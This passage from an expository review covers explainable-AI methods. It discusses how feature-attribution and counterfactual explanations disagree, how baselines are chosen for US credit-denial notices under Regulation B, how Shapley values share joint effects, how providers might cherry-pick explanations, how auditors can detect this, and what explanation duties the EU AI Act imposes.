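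The highest correlations were between methods with a common design. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it, had a correlation of 0.97 for the BiLSTM on one set of film reviews. This agreement is not evidence that either is right. The two approximations of SHAP, however, had an average correlation of only 0.28. Both are supposed to estimate Shapley values, so at least one must do so badly, unless they used different baselines.

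*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of an earlier paper, adds that explanations that look similar can have unrelated rankings. For one sentence from a film review, the heat maps look much alike, and nearly all highlight the word "technically". But the average correlation between their rankings is 0.01, because a full ranking also counts the order of all the words that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, there may be no fact about which one matters more.

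These correlations show that researchers need an independent reason to trust a method before using it as the standard for others. Several rankings may be right, but the correlations can't establish this, since most of the methods might work badly on transformers. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. That would select plausible explanations, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

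*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a program for comparing explanations visually, defends agreement as a practical indicator of robustness. This view has some support, because removal effects and Shapley values are the same for a given baseline when a model only adds up separate effects. Agreement between methods that calculate different quantities can therefore indicate that the choice between them hardly matters for the output being explained. But the methods may still share a mistake, such as an unsuitable baseline.

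Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two explanation methods is informative only when both use the same baseline, rule for missing variables, path, and altered inputs. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same variables, and then comparing how they treat missing variables. If everything matches and the results still differ, at least one program contains an error.

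### Averaging explanations or showing several

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposed responses to disagreement between explanations. Some researchers average the explanations from several methods, and others show users the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One group trains models so that LIME and SHAP agree on them. Bove and colleagues find this surprising, because an explanation method is supposed to provide information about the model, but here developers change the model to suit the method.

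As with scores, averaging explanations helps when they differ by random error, as LIME's do from run to run, but it can hide what matters when they were computed to answer different questions. The refused applicant's income contributed −10 and debt +6 relative to all applicants, while income contributed −30 and debt −8 relative to approved ones. The averages, −20 for income and −1 for debt, are correct for a baseline halfway between the two, but they make debt look unimportant, although it mattered in both comparisons.

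Showing both comparisons would avoid this. Bove and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which people understood a model better when they saw counterfactual explanations together with each variable's overall importance. They also cite studies in which conflicting explanations confused users and lowered their trust. A lender who shows several explanations should therefore state which question each one answers. Two unlabelled charts are hard to reconcile, but an applicant can easily reconcile "compared with all applicants, your debt helped you" with "compared with approved applicants, it hurt you."

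### What American lenders have to tell rejected applicants

In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and also covers certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender who uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons.

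The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons for a decision even when a complex algorithm makes it. In 2025 it withdrew this guidance along with much other guidance. In 2026 a final rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a group, whatever the lender intended. The 2026 rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The Act and the official interpretation of the notice requirements also remain in force, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons.

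Notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their applications or correct errors in their records. Shanklin and colleagues use these purposes to judge a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure groups related variables into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and lists the factors with the largest values.

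The purposes are good reasons to choose one baseline over another. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. This comparison shows applicants what kept them from qualifying, while a comparison with an outstanding applicant might direct them to differences that didn't matter. In a similar example, the official interpretation lets lenders name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

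However, its other example uses the average of all applicants as the baseline. Our refused applicant owed less than that average, so this baseline would remove debt from the list of reasons. The law's purposes therefore do more than its wording to determine which baseline to use.

Even a baseline at the passing score leaves a choice of whom to compare the applicant with. The hypothetical lender approves scores of 45 or more, and the applicant scored 16, which is 29 points too low. Someone with an income of 69 and a debt of 12 scores exactly 45, and so does someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 2.5. Income accounts for all 29 points of the gap between the applicant and the first person, but for only 10 points of the gap with the second, where debt accounts for the other 19 and becomes the main reason. Using an average over real applicants near the passing score avoids this arbitrary choice,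 though the lender still has to decide how near they must be.

### How to share a joint effect

The purposes are less helpful when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a model calculates the log-odds that an applicant will default, so a higher number means greater risk. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 only if both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

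| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first two factors have an effect only when both are present, so each gets half of their joint effect. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the first two factors would help more. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

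Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem, because an applicant may correct both of the factors in the notice:

| Two reasons in the notice | How the lender chose them | Drop if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | Largest Shapley values | 5.5 |
| Credit history, use of credit | Largest single corrections | 4 |
| Use of credit, late payments | Best pair to correct together | 7 |

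If the applicant's risk score is 3.5 above the limit for approval, correcting the use of credit is enough by itself, while an applicant who instead corrected late payments and inquiries would have to correct both. If the score is 6 above the limit, only acting on the third notice would lead to approval, though credit history would work equally well in place of use of credit. The best notice depends on how far the applicant is from approval and how many factors they can change.

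If a model adds a single penalty when an applicant has either or both of two problems, correcting only one problem leaves the penalty in place for an applicant who has both. A notice based on correcting one factor at a time could therefore omit the main reason for the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes don't determine how to share joint effects. A lender who uses Shapley values can say they avoid counting the same effect twice, but still has to justify using shares of a total to decide which reasons an applicant sees. The purpose of preventing discrimination raises a similar difficulty. If the model added 4 only for women with a short credit history, sex would have a Shapley value of 2, and the two-reason notice would leave it out.

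### Providers who choose the explanation that suits them

The discussion so far has assumed that the lender is trying to inform the applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such cooperative situations from adversarial ones, where the two sides' interests conflict. A developer who debugs a model wants the most revealing explanation available. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to sue wants an explanation that is hard to contest, and the law usually demands explanations in situations like this. Because there is no true explanation to compare against, the bank can choose among many explanations without stating anything false.

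*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a provider can get a convenient explanation without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another explanation method, change the method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a suitable result. The paper compares the counterfactual explanations that several programs produced for one refused credit application. One program changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 variables, including sex. The provider could therefore mention or avoid any variable by choosing the right program. Retraining the model would give the provider even more explanations to choose from, since the main reason for the same refusal often differs between equally accurate models.

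The best-known motive for choosing one explanation over another is to hide discrimination. Goethals and colleagues add several others, mostly hypothetical so far. A company could give easy advice to the applicants it wants and tell the others to double their income. An employer could tell a job applicant that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and show a paid advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. In each case the explanation may be technically correct.

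### What an auditor can detect

To catch a provider who selects explanations, an auditor needs a definition of selecting them unfairly. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the criterion the provider really adopted. The difficulty is that the auditor sees only the criterion the provider reports. In one of their examples, a lender has refused a woman's application and has found these two changes, among others, that would have led to approval:

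| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Variables changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| First explanation | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Second explanation | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first explanation is better if the criterion is to change as few variables as possible, and the second is better if it is distance, calculated after putting all the variables on a common scale. Both criteria are standard. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at the explanations first and then report distance as the criterion.

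Hinns and colleagues used census records and a model that predicts income to test whether an auditor could detect a provider selecting among explanations. Their imaginary provider ran a counterfactual program ten times per record and avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds, and could see that closer counterfactuals existed when the provider claimed to choose the closest one. If the provider instead claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, ties were so common that the auditor found no evidence of selection in the first 10 records and found it in only 8 of the first 100. An auditor who drew 10 of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time. If 8% of records contain such evidence, an auditor must check about 36 to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

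Detection is much harder when the auditor has less access. In a second experiment, Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one free to change any variable and the other barred from changing the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the quality of the explanations didn't reveal the restriction. If the auditor has only the explanations, detection is practically impossible. Even an auditor with full access, who can rerun the code to confirm that it produces the reported explanation, can't tell how many other runs the provider discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the method, the criterion and the random seeds in advance.

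Bordt and colleagues conclude, more radically, that an auditor who can run the model should test its decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant. In the example above, the auditor could change the applicant's gender on the form and see whether the decision changes. This is a much better test of whether the model uses gender than any explanation the lender supplies, though it wouldn't expose a model that uses a close substitute for gender. An applicant can't do this test without being able to run the model. Where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black-box models and require ones that people can understand directly.

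### What the EU AI Act asks for

When the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Bordt and colleagues found no general duty in it to explain decisions. Article 86 of the Act now entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include in their technical documentation the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Mahale quotes both provisions from the text as amended in 2026.

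Neither provision specifies a measure of correctness, a baseline or a definition of contribution. The American rules at least require an accurate description of the factors scored. "Clear and meaningful" describes how an explanation should appear to its reader, so either of the hypothetical lender's opposite statements about the applicant's debt could meet that standard.

Mahale proposes that companies file an explanation only if most defensible analyses lead to the same claim. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses would have to produce the most common claim, and the circuits in Mahale's test fell far short of this. The rule would prevent companies from filing claims that depend on an analyst's settings, but like other tests of agreement, it doesn't measure correctness. A standards body could make every company's analysts agree by prescribing one program and its settings,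 and the claim they agree on could still be false.
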